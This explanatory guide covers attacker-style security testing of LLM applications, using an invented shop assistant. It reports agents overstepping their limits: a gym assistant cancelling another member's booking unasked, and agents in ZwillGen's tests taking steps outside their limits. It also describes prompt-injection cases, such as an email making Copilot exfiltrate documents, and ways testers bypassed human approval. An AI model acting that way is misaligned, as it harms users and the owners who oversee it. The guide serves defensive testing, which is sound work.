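# How to search an AI application for vulnerabilities as an attacker would

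## The parts of an AI application and what counts as a vulnerability

Security testing of AI applications means finding, with the owner's permission, ways an attacker could turn an application against its owner or users. An AI application is a product built around a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. The application also includes the prompts, data sources, tools, memory and user interface that developers put around the model. Testers bring most of their methods from ordinary software security. Many of these carry over, but some need rework because a model handles its input differently from databases and web servers.

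The shop assistant is an invented AI application that an online shop runs for its customers and staff. Outside text reaches it through six channels: customer chat, inbound email, public forum posts that the shop has indexed for search, help articles written by staff, the tool descriptions of a third-party connector (a plug-in that links the assistant to another company's service), and notes that the assistant saves for later sessions. It can read order records, pay refunds, send email, display links and images, and write to its notes. Testers use "source" for an input channel that an attacker can influence, and "sink" for a capability that does harm when an attacker steers it.

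### One message through the shop assistant

A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back. Ordinary program code receives the message and builds a prompt around it. The code starts with the system prompt, which contains the developers' standing instructions on tone and refund policy, then adds descriptions of the available tools, the notes from earlier sessions and the customer's message. In the next step, called retrieval (often "RAG", for retrieval-augmented generation), the code searches the shop's stored documents for passages that resemble the question and adds what it finds, such as a staff article on damaged goods and a forum post about the same kettle. All of this goes into the context window, the single sequence of text, and in some products images or audio, that the model reads before it answers.

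To open a database or move money, the model must output a structured request that names a tool, which is a function outside the model, and includes the details the tool needs. The application reads the request, runs the order lookup and appends the result to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer context and outputs a request for a refund. The shop assistant counts as an agent because the model chooses the steps and carries out several of them with tools. Finally, the model writes a reply and the chat page displays it, turning link markup into a clickable link and fetching any image from the address in the reply.

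By the time the refund goes out, the context window has held text from the developers, the help desk, a connector vendor, a stranger on a forum, the customer and an earlier run of the assistant. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (2026) therefore treats prompt assembly as a security boundary. It adds that many teams see failures between components more often than at the obvious edges.

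### Why instructions and data mix

The refund policy and the forum post reach the model in the same form, as tokens (words or pieces of words) in one sequence, and every token of output depends on the whole sequence before it. Developers use role tags to label each stretch of text as system prompt, user message or tool output, and model makers train their models to give some roles more authority than others. But the tags are also tokens in the sequence, and although training makes the model likely to act on them, nothing enforces them.

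Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role tags affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell the tags apart from that activity, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening. It scored passages of the model's own reasoning as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation under a user tag. The style of the text, which any outsider can imitate, had outweighed the tag. This result comes from one conversation on one open model, though the researchers found the same pattern in others. They also found that across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where role confusion, the model's mistaking of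 one role's text for another's, was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

The mixing does not need an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up a simulated email client and instructed it to summarise some messages and to obey nothing inside them. One harmless message asked its recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model sent it. To measure the tendency they treated a model $g$ as taking two inputs, instructions and data, and moved a small extra task $x$ from one to the other:

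$$\operatorname{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\;\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\;x+d),\; g(s+x,\;d)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the main task, $d$ is the data, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much two output distributions differ, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many examples. A model that simply concatenated its two inputs would score zero, since moving $x$ would change nothing.

For real models, the researchers used a proxy that could be counted. The main task might be to judge the sentiment of a passage, while the extra task asks for the name of a group of crows; if "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the extra task. The score is the share of extra tasks the model ignored when they appeared in the data, counting only those it carried out when they appeared in the instructions. With plain prompts, nine models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. Stating explicitly which part was data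 raised GPT-4's score from 20.8% to 95.3%, which still left hundreds of failures (and GPT-4 had helped to write the test set, so its score may be too high). Fine-tuning, or further training, raised the average for the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 95.5%, but on average they then carried out fewer of the tasks they were supposed to. The models are old and the percentages are out of date, but testers still need to know that wording and training both raised the score without completely separating instructions from data.

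### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

An older problem that web testers know, SQL injection, looks similar. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program pastes a customer's surname into the text of a query, the customer can type a fragment of SQL instead of a name and the database will run it. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the developer sends the command with a placeholder and sends the surname separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command. A tester who finds the pasted query can therefore recommend one change that removes the vulnerability for every possible input.

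David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the resemblance between the two misleads people with experience in web security. A database engine handles commands and values differently, so a developer can keep them apart. But a model only predicts the next token, so there is no separate place to put the forum post. Blocking known bad phrases does not help much, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

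Zverev and colleagues make the same comparison but are more hopeful. Databases gained a way to separate instructions from data, and processors gained memory regions that cannot run as code, so perhaps a new model architecture could do something similar. The disagreement changes little for a product being tested today. If a tester finds that the model followed text in a forum post, there is no equivalent of the parameterised query to fix it, so the tester must also ask what the application then allowed the model to do.

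### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker is the user, as when a customer types the instructions into the shop's chat, and indirect if the instructions arrive through other content, such as an inbound email or an indexed forum post. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) described the indirect form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, when most people assumed that only the user could prompt the model. An indirect attacker needs no account or access to the chat window. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot fetch internal company documents and send them to an outside server when the victim had only asked it for ordinary work (ByteByteGo, *LLM Security Basics*).

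Organisations define prompt injection differently. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), counts any user input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, even by accident. It includes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to disregard its safety rules. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to instructions planted by someone other than the user or the AI. A customer who persuades the shop assistant to ignore its refund policy has therefore committed prompt injection under OWASP's definition but not under OpenAI's.

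Research on defences often starts from a simpler division between trusted and untrusted text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), for example, assumes a trusted prompt from the system's designers and untrusted data from documents, tools and web pages. The shop assistant is harder to divide this way because outsiders can influence its connector's tool descriptions and its own saved notes, both of which appear alongside the developers' instructions.

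How much this matters in practice is still uncertain. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its top ten risks, in which practitioners again ranked prompt injection first. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that a ranking by recorded incidents alone would have left it off the list. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may well be right, but the incident count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger.

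### Unwanted words and unauthorised acts

Suppose a tester gets the shop assistant to write an insulting poem about the shop. The poem is embarrassing, and the owner may want to know about it, but the tester has obtained nothing that the shop's rules deny to a customer. If the tester instead obtains another customer's address, or a refund on an order that does not qualify, the application has a security vulnerability, because it has let an attacker do something unauthorised.

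Vendors sort reports in roughly this way. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any action by the victim, and as important if the victim has to click something. Microsoft separately assesses injections that only influence the generated output, which it calls a "content-related issue", and treats extracting the system prompt as out of scope. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of attacker text that reliably hijacks a victim's agent, but rejects jailbreaks that produce rude language. Google's programme also judges attacks by their effect rather than their technique. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, it excludes prompt injections as such but pays its highest reward for attacks that modify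 a victim's account or data.

ByteByteGo cites two incidents that show the difference, although it puts them under one heading. Someone manipulated a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell an SUV for one dollar, but the chatbot only produced text. Someone else manipulated a cryptocurrency trading agent into transferring 55 ether (ETH).

This distinction is not always clear. Microsoft's wording requires harm to "another user", but a customer who cheats the shop into giving a refund takes the shop's money without harming any other user. A shop that used the table unchanged would misclassify one of its most likely losses. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) notes more generally that AI vulnerabilities often fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix.

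### The confused deputy

Unauthorised acts of this kind are called confused deputy problems, after a 1988 paper by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code, had permission to write files in its own system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory and which the user could not write to directly. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

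A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers for that person's ends. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", its own licence and the user's. The compiler had no way to state which of them it meant to use for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. Users can then hand over only permissions they have.

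The shop assistant issues refunds on the shop's authority and also reads text from strangers. If an inbound email gets it to issue a refund, each part may have worked as its developers intended. The model produced a well-formed request, and the refund tool confirmed that the request came from the assistant, but no part checked on whose behalf the assistant was acting. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because no repair to the model itself removes the risk the way capabilities removed it for the compiler.

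Developers can still apply Hardy's idea in the code around the model. David C passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. The shop assistant would then have no refund tool while it read email from an unknown sender. The refund tool could also take the customer's identity from the login session, not from the model. Ordinary code enforces both rules, so a tester can check for them and report a missing one as a finding that developers can fix.

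### What testers ask, and where they look

Three kinds of security work address these problems. Threat modelling identifies what could go wrong and how bad it would be. A team can do it from design drawings before the product exists. For the shop assistant, it might record that strangers' forum posts reach a model that can send email. Penetration testing checks whether an attacker can exploit a weakness in the running system, with a working demonstration as evidence. Red teaming starts from an adversary's objective, such as stealing refund money, and tests whether a determined team could reach it by any permitted route and whether the defenders would notice. Instead of attacking through the chat, that team might get a misleading help article past the staff. AI companies often use "red teaming" more loosely for any hostile probing of a model, including attempts to get offensive output, so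 it helps if a client and a tester first agree on what the work is meant to find out.

All of this work depends on a mental model, a simplified picture of the system that the tester uses to work out where to look next. In the shop assistant, forum posts enter the context window, the model can write notes, and later sessions read those notes. The tester can therefore ask whether a forum post retrieved for one customer could lead the model to write a note that changes how the assistant treats the next customer.

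A tester who tries prompts from a list of known attacks would be unlikely to ask that question. Pasting the whole list into the chat tests only one of the six sources, and perhaps none of the sinks. If no attack succeeds, that is weak evidence that even the chat is secure. Ye and colleagues point out that a model can resist an injected instruction because it recognises where the text came from or because the text resembles an attack from its training, and only recognising the source carries over to new attacks. In their agent test, a standard injection succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts against every model but one. But in earlier studies they cite, human testers and adaptive attacks succeeded nearly every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

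Lists of well-known prompts take little effort to run, though, and a team can rerun them after every release. A failure on one of these prompts is still a real failure. The mental model can also be wrong. Microsoft warns that threat modelling works only on the system as it actually operates, and design documents tend to show a simpler one. A tester who learned about the shop assistant from a diagram that left out the saved notes would have no reason to ask about them.

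## Choosing the attacker, the goal and the limits of the test

A tester who understands the shop assistant well can think of more attacks than a team has time to try. Japan AISI, a national AI safety institute, says in its 2025 guide to red teaming that exhaustive testing is difficult when a system accepts ordinary language, and advises teams to choose what to test based on the actual risks. For the shop, that means deciding what it most needs to protect and who might attack it.

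### Assets, and what the assistant must never do

In its 2026 guidance on threat modelling, Microsoft tells teams to start with the assets worth protecting before they think about attacks. Most security teams would list databases and passwords from habit. Microsoft adds users' safety, their trust in the system's output, the integrity of instructions and context, and the integrity of an agent's actions and their consequences.

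The shop's order records are an obvious asset, but the integrity of the model's instructions and actions is an asset too. Integrity of instructions means that the model reads the refund policy the developers wrote, and that nobody has added a second policy to the saved notes. Integrity of actions means that refunds go only to customers who are owed them, and an attacker can violate it without stealing any records.

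According to Microsoft, teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. It gives no figures for this, but one likely reason is that nobody can look at a log and see whether trust has failed. It helps to turn each asset into acts that the assistant must never perform. The shop might settle on four rules:

- The assistant never pays a refund that the written policy excludes.
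- It never reveals one customer's order record to another customer or to an outsider.
- It never shows a customer a link to, or an image from, a site the shop has not approved.
- It never saves a note in one customer's session that changes how it treats another customer.

A tester can check each of these against records. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) recommends that the people responsible for a system write such limits when they first propose it, because doing so often exposes unstated assumptions. Microsoft adds that a team should rethink any feature it cannot defend without unacceptable harm. For example, if the shop could not enforce its refund rule, the assistant might be limited to proposing refunds, leaving staff to pay them.

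These limits also cover accidents. The law firm ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) describes a gym member in Australia who asked an AI assistant to book a class. The assistant cancelled another member's hold and moved its user up the waiting list, though nobody had told it to. No attacker was involved, but the gym would presumably have put this behavior on its list.

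### Four attackers for the shop assistant

According to *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026), Google's AI red team starts an exercise by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want. For an AI application, it is most useful to describe an attacker's abilities in terms of what they can write to, read and know. The places they can write to determine which sources they can use, the places they can read determine whether stolen information gets back to them, and their knowledge determines how much they have to guess.

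| Attacker | Can write to | Can read | Knows at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chat, email and the forum | The assistant's replies and their own orders | The public refund policy |
| Outsider | Email and the forum | Public pages and any email the assistant sends them | That the shop uses an assistant |
| Compromised connector supplier | The connector's tool descriptions | Whatever the assistant sends to the connector | How the connector works |
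| Insider who writes help articles | Staff help articles | Internal documents and the orders their job requires | Refund limits and how the shop reviews articles |

None of the four can write to the saved notes directly, so each would have to get the assistant to do it.

The customer wants a refund on an order that the policy excludes. The attack succeeds only when the test payment system records that refund, even if a chat reply has promised the money.

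The outsider wants another customer's home address. The team puts an invented address, used nowhere else, into a test customer's order record. One tester plays that customer and asks the assistant an ordinary question. The attack succeeds if the address arrives in a mailbox or web server log that the testers control. It does not succeed if the assistant only shows the address to that customer, because the outsider cannot see the chat.

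In the third case, someone has broken into the company that makes the connector. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes how such an attacker can change an agent's behaviour by adding plain-language instructions, without altering any program file. This attacker wants to keep influencing the assistant even after the connector is removed. The testers alter a tool description, run a session, restore the original description and open a new session. They have proof that the influence lasts if the assistant then shows a customer a link to the testers' site because of a note it saved earlier.

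The insider can look up orders but cannot approve large refunds, and wants one for a friend. The attack succeeds if the insider's article passes the shop's usual review and the assistant then pays a refund that the insider's account could not approve. Without that last condition, the test might count a refund that the insider was already allowed to approve. Majumdar and colleagues, citing earlier work, say that most AI experts fail to consider insiders.

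### Microsoft's scheme for describing an attack

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, January 2025) presents the scheme Microsoft's AI red team uses to describe attacks. The team based it on more than 80 operations since 2021. The scheme has five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the techniques they use, the weakness that makes the attack possible, and the impact. The actor can be an ordinary user who causes harm by accident.

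One example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer, and the technique is to send a message containing hidden instructions. The weakness is that the model mixes instructions and data, so the assistant shows the user a malicious link. The impact depends on what the link does, which could be to install malware.

An entry for the shop's outsider might list two weaknesses: the model follows instructions in an email, and the application leaves the order lookup and outgoing email available while the model reads mail from a stranger. These are worth recording separately because the developers can fix only the second with ordinary code. The scheme has no separate place for what the actor can read or what would prove success, so testers need to add both. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such frameworks are often too restrictive and encourage other teams to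 adapt theirs.

Although impact comes last in the scheme, they advise teams to start there and work backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. The model's abilities can then rule out some tests. For example, a small model may be unable to read base64, which encodes data as ordinary characters, so hiding instructions in base64 would probably waste the testers' time. If the shop later switches to a more capable model, it has to revisit that decision. The same model also poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

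Other lessons in the paper support testing more than the model. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in languages with little training data to discover internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to generate a script that called those functions, and ran it to extract private user data. In another, they found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a video-processing program, in a product that used generative AI. An attacker could upload a crafted video file and potentially reach internal resources without fooling the model. If the shop tested only prompts, it would miss a similar flaw in the code that handles email attachments.

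Microsoft's June 2026 update, written after a year of testing agents, added seven failure modes and gave more weight to human approval. Microsoft's testers bypassed this control more consistently than any other. They wore reviewers down with repeated requests, or divided a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. The update says this happened at "very high frequency" but gives no counts, so the shop can't use it to estimate how likely its own reviewers are to fail. Even so, if staff must approve large refunds, the test should include the approval screen.

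### Covering every component or pursuing one goal

A test that covers every component starts from the design. For the shop assistant, it would include all six sources, all four sinks and the code between them. A test based on one attacker's goal, as in red teaming, might start with the outsider as the attacker and the customer's address as the goal.

*Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, from the security company LevelBlue, recommends the component test for a system that is new or about to launch, when engineers need findings they can trace to particular parts. It recommends the goal-led test for systems that already handle sensitive data or serve customers, especially if the owner wants to know whether the security staff would notice an attack. The goal-led test usually involves more of the organisation, because the testers need agreed targets, limits on what the agent may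 do, emergency contacts and a way to undo changes. It produces an account of the attack, including what the defenders missed.

Each kind of test can miss serious weaknesses. If the outsider obtains the address by email on the first day, the shop gets a vivid report but learns nothing about its connector. In a component test, the testers might find that forum posts can influence answers and that the model can write notes, but record both as minor and never try them together.

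LevelBlue suggests running the component test first and the goal-led test after the shop has fixed the flaws found in the first. LevelBlue has an interest in recommending both tests because it sells them, but the order makes sense. Paying a team for weeks of realistic attack makes little sense if an obvious flaw lets them in within an hour. If the shop can afford only one test before launch, the component test is the better choice, because nobody yet knows where the assistant is weak.

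### Testing with or without the design documents

Black-box testers know nothing about how the system works inside, white-box testers have its design and other internal information, and gray-box testers have some of that information. Japan AISI advises teams to choose among these approaches for each component. If the shop rents its model from another company, testers can usually examine the model only from outside, but the shop can give them the code that assembles the prompt and pays refunds. The choice also depends on the attacker, since an insider would know things that a stranger would have to discover.

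Black-box testing comes closest to an outsider's position. But a real outsider can take months, while a hired tester may have two weeks and could spend most of it learning what one diagram would have shown. Outsiders may also learn about the system quickly. Many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's testers depended on details of the system's design or capabilities, which the testers often got by asking the system. If the shop copied Microsoft's exclusion of system prompt extraction into a test of its agent, it could rule out a step that Microsoft's own testers found useful.

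Documents save time, but testers who start with them learn less about what an outsider could discover. As a compromise, a tester can test for a day or two without them and record what the assistant reveals, then read the documents and check them against the running system.

### How much of the system to examine

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming has narrowed from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in models. They want teams to test the model and also examine the system at seven stages, from first proposal to retirement. At the proposal stage, a team would ask whether the task needs AI at all. In the shop's case, it might also ask why a program that reads strangers' email should be able to pay refunds.

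Their paper argues from history and other people's research and does not measure how testers spend their time. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* breaks down the products Microsoft tested. Apps and features made up 45%, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots 15%, so about three quarters were more than bare models. These figures don't show how much of each product the testers examined, and Microsoft may be unusual. There is less disagreement about where the danger lies. Fabian and Rosenblatt also say that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only once a company has built a model into a product and given it the ability to act.

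Interviews with red teamers offer some support for starting earlier. *Organization Matters* (2025) found that red teaming typically begins after development is complete, when findings can mean costly rework. This often creates unspoken limits on what testers may challenge. One participant's team got into the back end of a weather prediction system and paused its sensors, but the defenders had no way to fix the flaw. Interviews cannot show how common such cases are.

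There is also a good case for a narrow scope. HiddenLayer, an AI security vendor, warns that a vague or overly broad scope can dilute a test. Testing a model by itself makes sense for the company that makes it, because the company cannot inspect every application customers will build on it. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists finding new risks, testing existing safeguards and creating new safety measurements among the benefits of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues concede that their proposal needs organisational changes and better tools, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI.

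A team can resolve much of this dispute by separating what it discusses from what it tests. The shop could discuss everything from the refund power to the connector contract in one afternoon, then spend its two weeks of testing on attacks by the customer and the outsider. It should state in the plan that the test leaves out the supplier and the insider, or someone will later mistake the absence of findings for evidence of safety. Testing the model alone would be a poor use of those two weeks, since the shop cannot retrain a rented model and most of what it can fix is in the application around it.

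### Rules of engagement

The rules of engagement are a written agreement on what the testers may do. They start with permission, which the shop can give only for systems it controls. Google's red team attacks only systems, services and devices that its parent company, Alphabet, fully owns and manages. For third-party services, Japan AISI tells testers to follow the provider's terms of use and avoid large volumes of queries or changes that could affect other users. The shop's testers would therefore imitate the compromised supplier by building a copy of the connector and altering the copy.

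The shop's testers also need at least two invented customers, so that one can try to steal from the other. Fabian and Rosenblatt write that if Google's testers find a flaw that might give them access to real customer data, they take steps to make sure they never touch that data. With invented records, the shop's testers can prove the same flaw without exposing real customers' data.

Testing the live service can slow it down, set off alarms or leave lasting changes. Testing a separate copy avoids most of these problems, but the results may differ from those on the live system. The shop has a strong reason to use a copy, because an attack planted in the public forum could reach a real customer through retrieval. The testers should also save the assistant's notes beforehand and restore them afterwards. The agreement should also specify how much proof the shop wants. Japan AISI distinguishes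 between showing that an attack is possible, gathering evidence that it would probably work and carrying it out.

Everyone should know in advance what stops the test and whom to call. The shop's testers might stop if a real customer's record appears, an email leaves the test mailboxes or a refund reaches the real payment provider. They should report an urgent vulnerability immediately. A real attack could also begin during the test. Partly for this reason, Google's testers keep a detailed log, which defenders can use to tell the testers' activity from an intruder's.

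Agents make these limits harder to keep. ZwillGen reports that in its own tests, agents repeatedly took steps nobody had requested, some outside their assigned limits. It warns that a written safety instruction is not an enforceable boundary if the agent can reinterpret or change it. The same caution applies to automated testers. The test copy of the refund tool should therefore have no credentials for the real payment provider, so that no instruction can make it move real money.

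## Drawing the system and marking its trust boundaries

Once the shop and its testers have agreed on the attackers, goals and limits, they need a diagram of how an attack could pass from one part of the system to another. Most security teams draw a data flow diagram, which shows outside parties, processes, data stores and the data that flows between them. They then mark the trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between people or parts that the shop trusts to different degrees. These boundaries matter because a program on one side may rely on something that was true only on the other.

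### Building the diagram step by step

Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has teams write down what the system is for before they draw it. They do this in scenarios that describe the steps of a typical interaction and the users and outside systems involved. One scenario for the shop assistant is the customer with the cracked kettle. Another is the connector supplier changing a tool description, which is easy to forget because no customer takes part.

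*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) points out that all styles of diagram use the same four kinds of element. It is easiest to add these in a fixed order, with the boundaries last.

Outside parties are the people and systems that the application does not control. For the shop assistant, these are customers, staff, strangers who send email or post on the forum, the connector supplier, the payment provider and the company that rents out the model. Any website that hosts an image in a reply is also an outside party, because the customer's browser will contact it to load the image.

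Processes act on data. The shop's processes are a chat page, a mail handler, an indexer that copies forum posts and help articles into the search index, a prompt builder, the model, and a tool runner that executes the model's tool calls.

Stores keep data for later. They include the order records, the search index, the saved notes, the list of tool descriptions and the conversation log.

Each flow is an arrow and needs a label for the data it carries. "Forum posts" is more useful than "HTTPS", which names only the transport. The notes need two arrows, one from the tool runner that saves them and one to the prompt builder that reads them back. A single line without arrowheads would hide the return route. A sketch doesn't need every arrow. Adam Shostack, who wrote a well-known book on threat modelling, draws some sketches with only the hostile flow and others with the response as well in *Five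 Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The response matters to a tester whenever it could carry something the attacker wants.

The reviewer marks the trust boundaries last. Salesforce's *Create a Threat Model* gives examples from ordinary software, such as the line between the internet and a company's internal network, or between a system that runs customers' code and one that runs the company's own. Its sample diagram of a blogging server numbers the five flows that cross a boundary, which gives the reviewer a list of places to check. In these flows, an administrator enters authors' addresses, the server sends the authors reset tokens, the authors set passphrases and write posts, and anonymous readers see the posts as web pages.

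### The shop assistant's boundaries

At each line, testers of an AI application can ask who wrote the data and whose permissions apply to what happens next. For the shop assistant, the answers look like this:

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who wrote it | Whose permissions apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customers and strangers to the application | Chat messages and email | Whoever sent them | A logged-in customer has a customer's rights; a stranger's email proves no identity |
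| 2. Forum and help desk to the search index | Posts and articles | Anyone on the forum; staff | The author could write in only one place, but the text can now appear in many sessions |
| 3. Connector supplier to the tool list | Tool descriptions | The supplier | The supplier has no rights over refunds, but its text sits beside the developers' instructions |
| 4. Prompt builder to the model | The whole context window | All of the above, the developers and earlier runs of the model | Nothing enforces the differences between authors |
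| 5. Model to the tool runner | Requests for refunds, email, notes and order lookups | The model, influenced by everything it read | The shop's own |
| 6. Model to the chat page | Replies, links and images | The model, influenced in the same way | The reply carries the shop's name and loads in the customer's browser |
| 7. One session to the next | Saved notes | The model, perhaps repeating a stranger | One person's text can affect another person's session |
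| 8. The shop to the model's owner | Prompts, including order records | All of the authors at boundary 4 | The shop's control ends and its contract with the owner applies |

The kettle message crosses boundary 1 when it arrives, boundaries 8 and 4 on its way to the rented model, and boundary 5 when the model requests an order lookup. The result returns to the context window, so the conversation crosses boundaries 8, 4 and 5 again before the refund goes out. Permissions change most at boundary 5, where text that a stranger may have influenced becomes a request made with the shop's authority.

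### What the model adds

An ordinary web shop would already have something like boundaries 1 and 2. The others are needed mostly because of how the application builds prompts and acts on the model's output.

Prompt assembly is an odd trust boundary because it removes the distinctions between pieces of input where one would expect a check. *Silent Egress* (2026) also places an agent's trust boundary at this step. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, NCC Group, 2024) describes a program that joins a username, an account balance and other fields with line breaks. An attacker who can put line breaks into a username may be able to add a false balance that the model accepts. Brauchler notes that this may succeed even when ordinary code has cleaned the field properly, because a model interprets its input loosely. Testers should therefore find out how the prompt builder marks the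 start and end of each piece.

In a retrieval system, text crosses a trust boundary when the indexer stores it and again, perhaps months later, when the prompt builder fetches it. Microsoft describes retrieval, transformation, storage and reuse as places where "trust assumptions quietly accumulate". Staff review the help articles but may never have reviewed the forum posts, and the prompt builder receives both from the same index. Retrieval can also carry data across a boundary in the other direction, from the index to the user. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha (2026) warns that a search index without access controls can return documents the user has no right to read. For example, a customer's question could bring up an internal article on refund limits.

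The model's output needs a trust boundary even when the model calls no tools. Brauchler gives the example of an application that produces comma-separated tables. If an attacker gets the model to add a comma, the next program to read the table may put a value in the wrong column.

Data crosses a trust boundary when an agent calls a tool and again when the tool returns a result. *ToolMinimize* (2026) classes the boundary between an agent and its tools as semi-trusted, because the agent's operator chooses a tool but a different company may run it under its own data policies. One user request can trigger 5 to 20 tool calls, so the shop's connector could receive pieces of a customer's record many times in one conversation. Dehghantanha lists tool outputs among the parts that a system should handle defensively, which would include the connector's replies.

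Saved memory is harder to draw because more than one component writes to it. In the system that *MemLineage* (2026) describes, the program around the model writes some entries at a user's request, and the agent writes others when it judges something worth keeping. A retrieval step later selects some of these entries for the next prompt. Separating protected policies from users' preferences and history helps, but the trust boundary remains. According to *From Storage to Steering* (2026), an attacker can use ordinary conversation to plant text among the preferences and history, and the agent may later use that text to decide which tools to call and in what order.

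The shop assistant is a single agent, but suppose the shop split it into one agent that reads email and another that pays refunds. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives a compact notation for the flows in such a system:

$$(u, q, a), \qquad (a, t, \mathit{args}), \qquad (a_1, a_2, \mathit{msg})$$

In this system, a user sends a query to an agent, an agent calls a tool with arguments, and one agent sends a message to another. For example, the email agent might send the refund agent a message saying that a customer is owed £40. The message comes from inside the shop, but a stranger may have supplied every word of it. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* therefore tells teams to define the trust relationships and permissions between agents explicitly.

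NCC Group's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures* describes a stricter design, in which a coordinating model reads the user's request and a list of the models that have recently run, but never their output. A malicious email could then mislead the email agent without reaching the coordinator. But the coordinator can't change its plan based on the email's contents, which an assistant that handles complaints would often need to do.

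### Whether to draw the model as untrusted

Brauchler argues that designers should treat the language model as a potential threat actor and deny it any asset they would deny an attacker. Dehghantanha likewise assumes that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, and calls it an "untrusted code generator". But he also places the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, in the trusted computing base. This is the set of components that would undermine the security of the whole system if they were compromised.

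These positions are compatible because "trusted" has two meanings. The shop depends on the weights because it would be in trouble if someone replaced them. That doesn't mean it can rely on the model's output after the model has read a stranger's email. The diagram can show the model inside the shop's outer boundary with a second boundary around it, so that every output crosses that second boundary before anything acts on it.

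Brauchler's rule works well for order lookups. A customer may see their own orders, so the model can have the same access during that customer's session, as long as ordinary code takes the customer's identity from the login. The rule is harder to apply to refunds. No customer may issue their own refund, so taken literally, the rule would remove the model's refund tool. The shop can keep the tool if ordinary code checks the order against the written policy before paying, because the model would then only be submitting a refund request, which any customer may do.

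But ordinary code can't check everything. If the policy covers goods that arrive damaged and the model judges the damage from a photograph, the shop is relying on the model however the testers draw the diagram. The testers should mark that decision on the diagram, and the shop can limit its losses by capping the amount or sending larger claims to staff.

How far to trust the output also depends on what text the model has been given. Brauchler says in *AI and Cyber Security* that a model exposed to untrusted data becomes "an agent of that data". It would be useful to label the model, for each scenario, with the least trusted author whose text could be in the context window. In any session where the shop assistant uses retrieval, that could be anyone with a forum account.

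Trust labels also depend on the diagram's purpose. *ToolMinimize* treats the line between user and agent as trusted because the user chose to use the agent. That makes sense when the aim is to protect the user's private data from the companies behind the tools. The shop must protect itself against customers too, so it would label the same line untrusted.

"Untrusted component" is probably a better label for the model than "threat actor". In *PHANTOM-B*, a paper that introduces a list of threats for systems built on language models, Shostack (2026) warns against attributing human intent to the models. A team that imagines a scheming model may pay too little attention to the person who wrote the email. "Untrusted component" also covers accidents, such as when the gym assistant cancelled another member's hold with no attacker involved. Treating the model as untrusted is a sound default for anything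 it can trigger, but this doesn't protect the shop where the model's judgement is the decision.

### Three published approaches to the diagram

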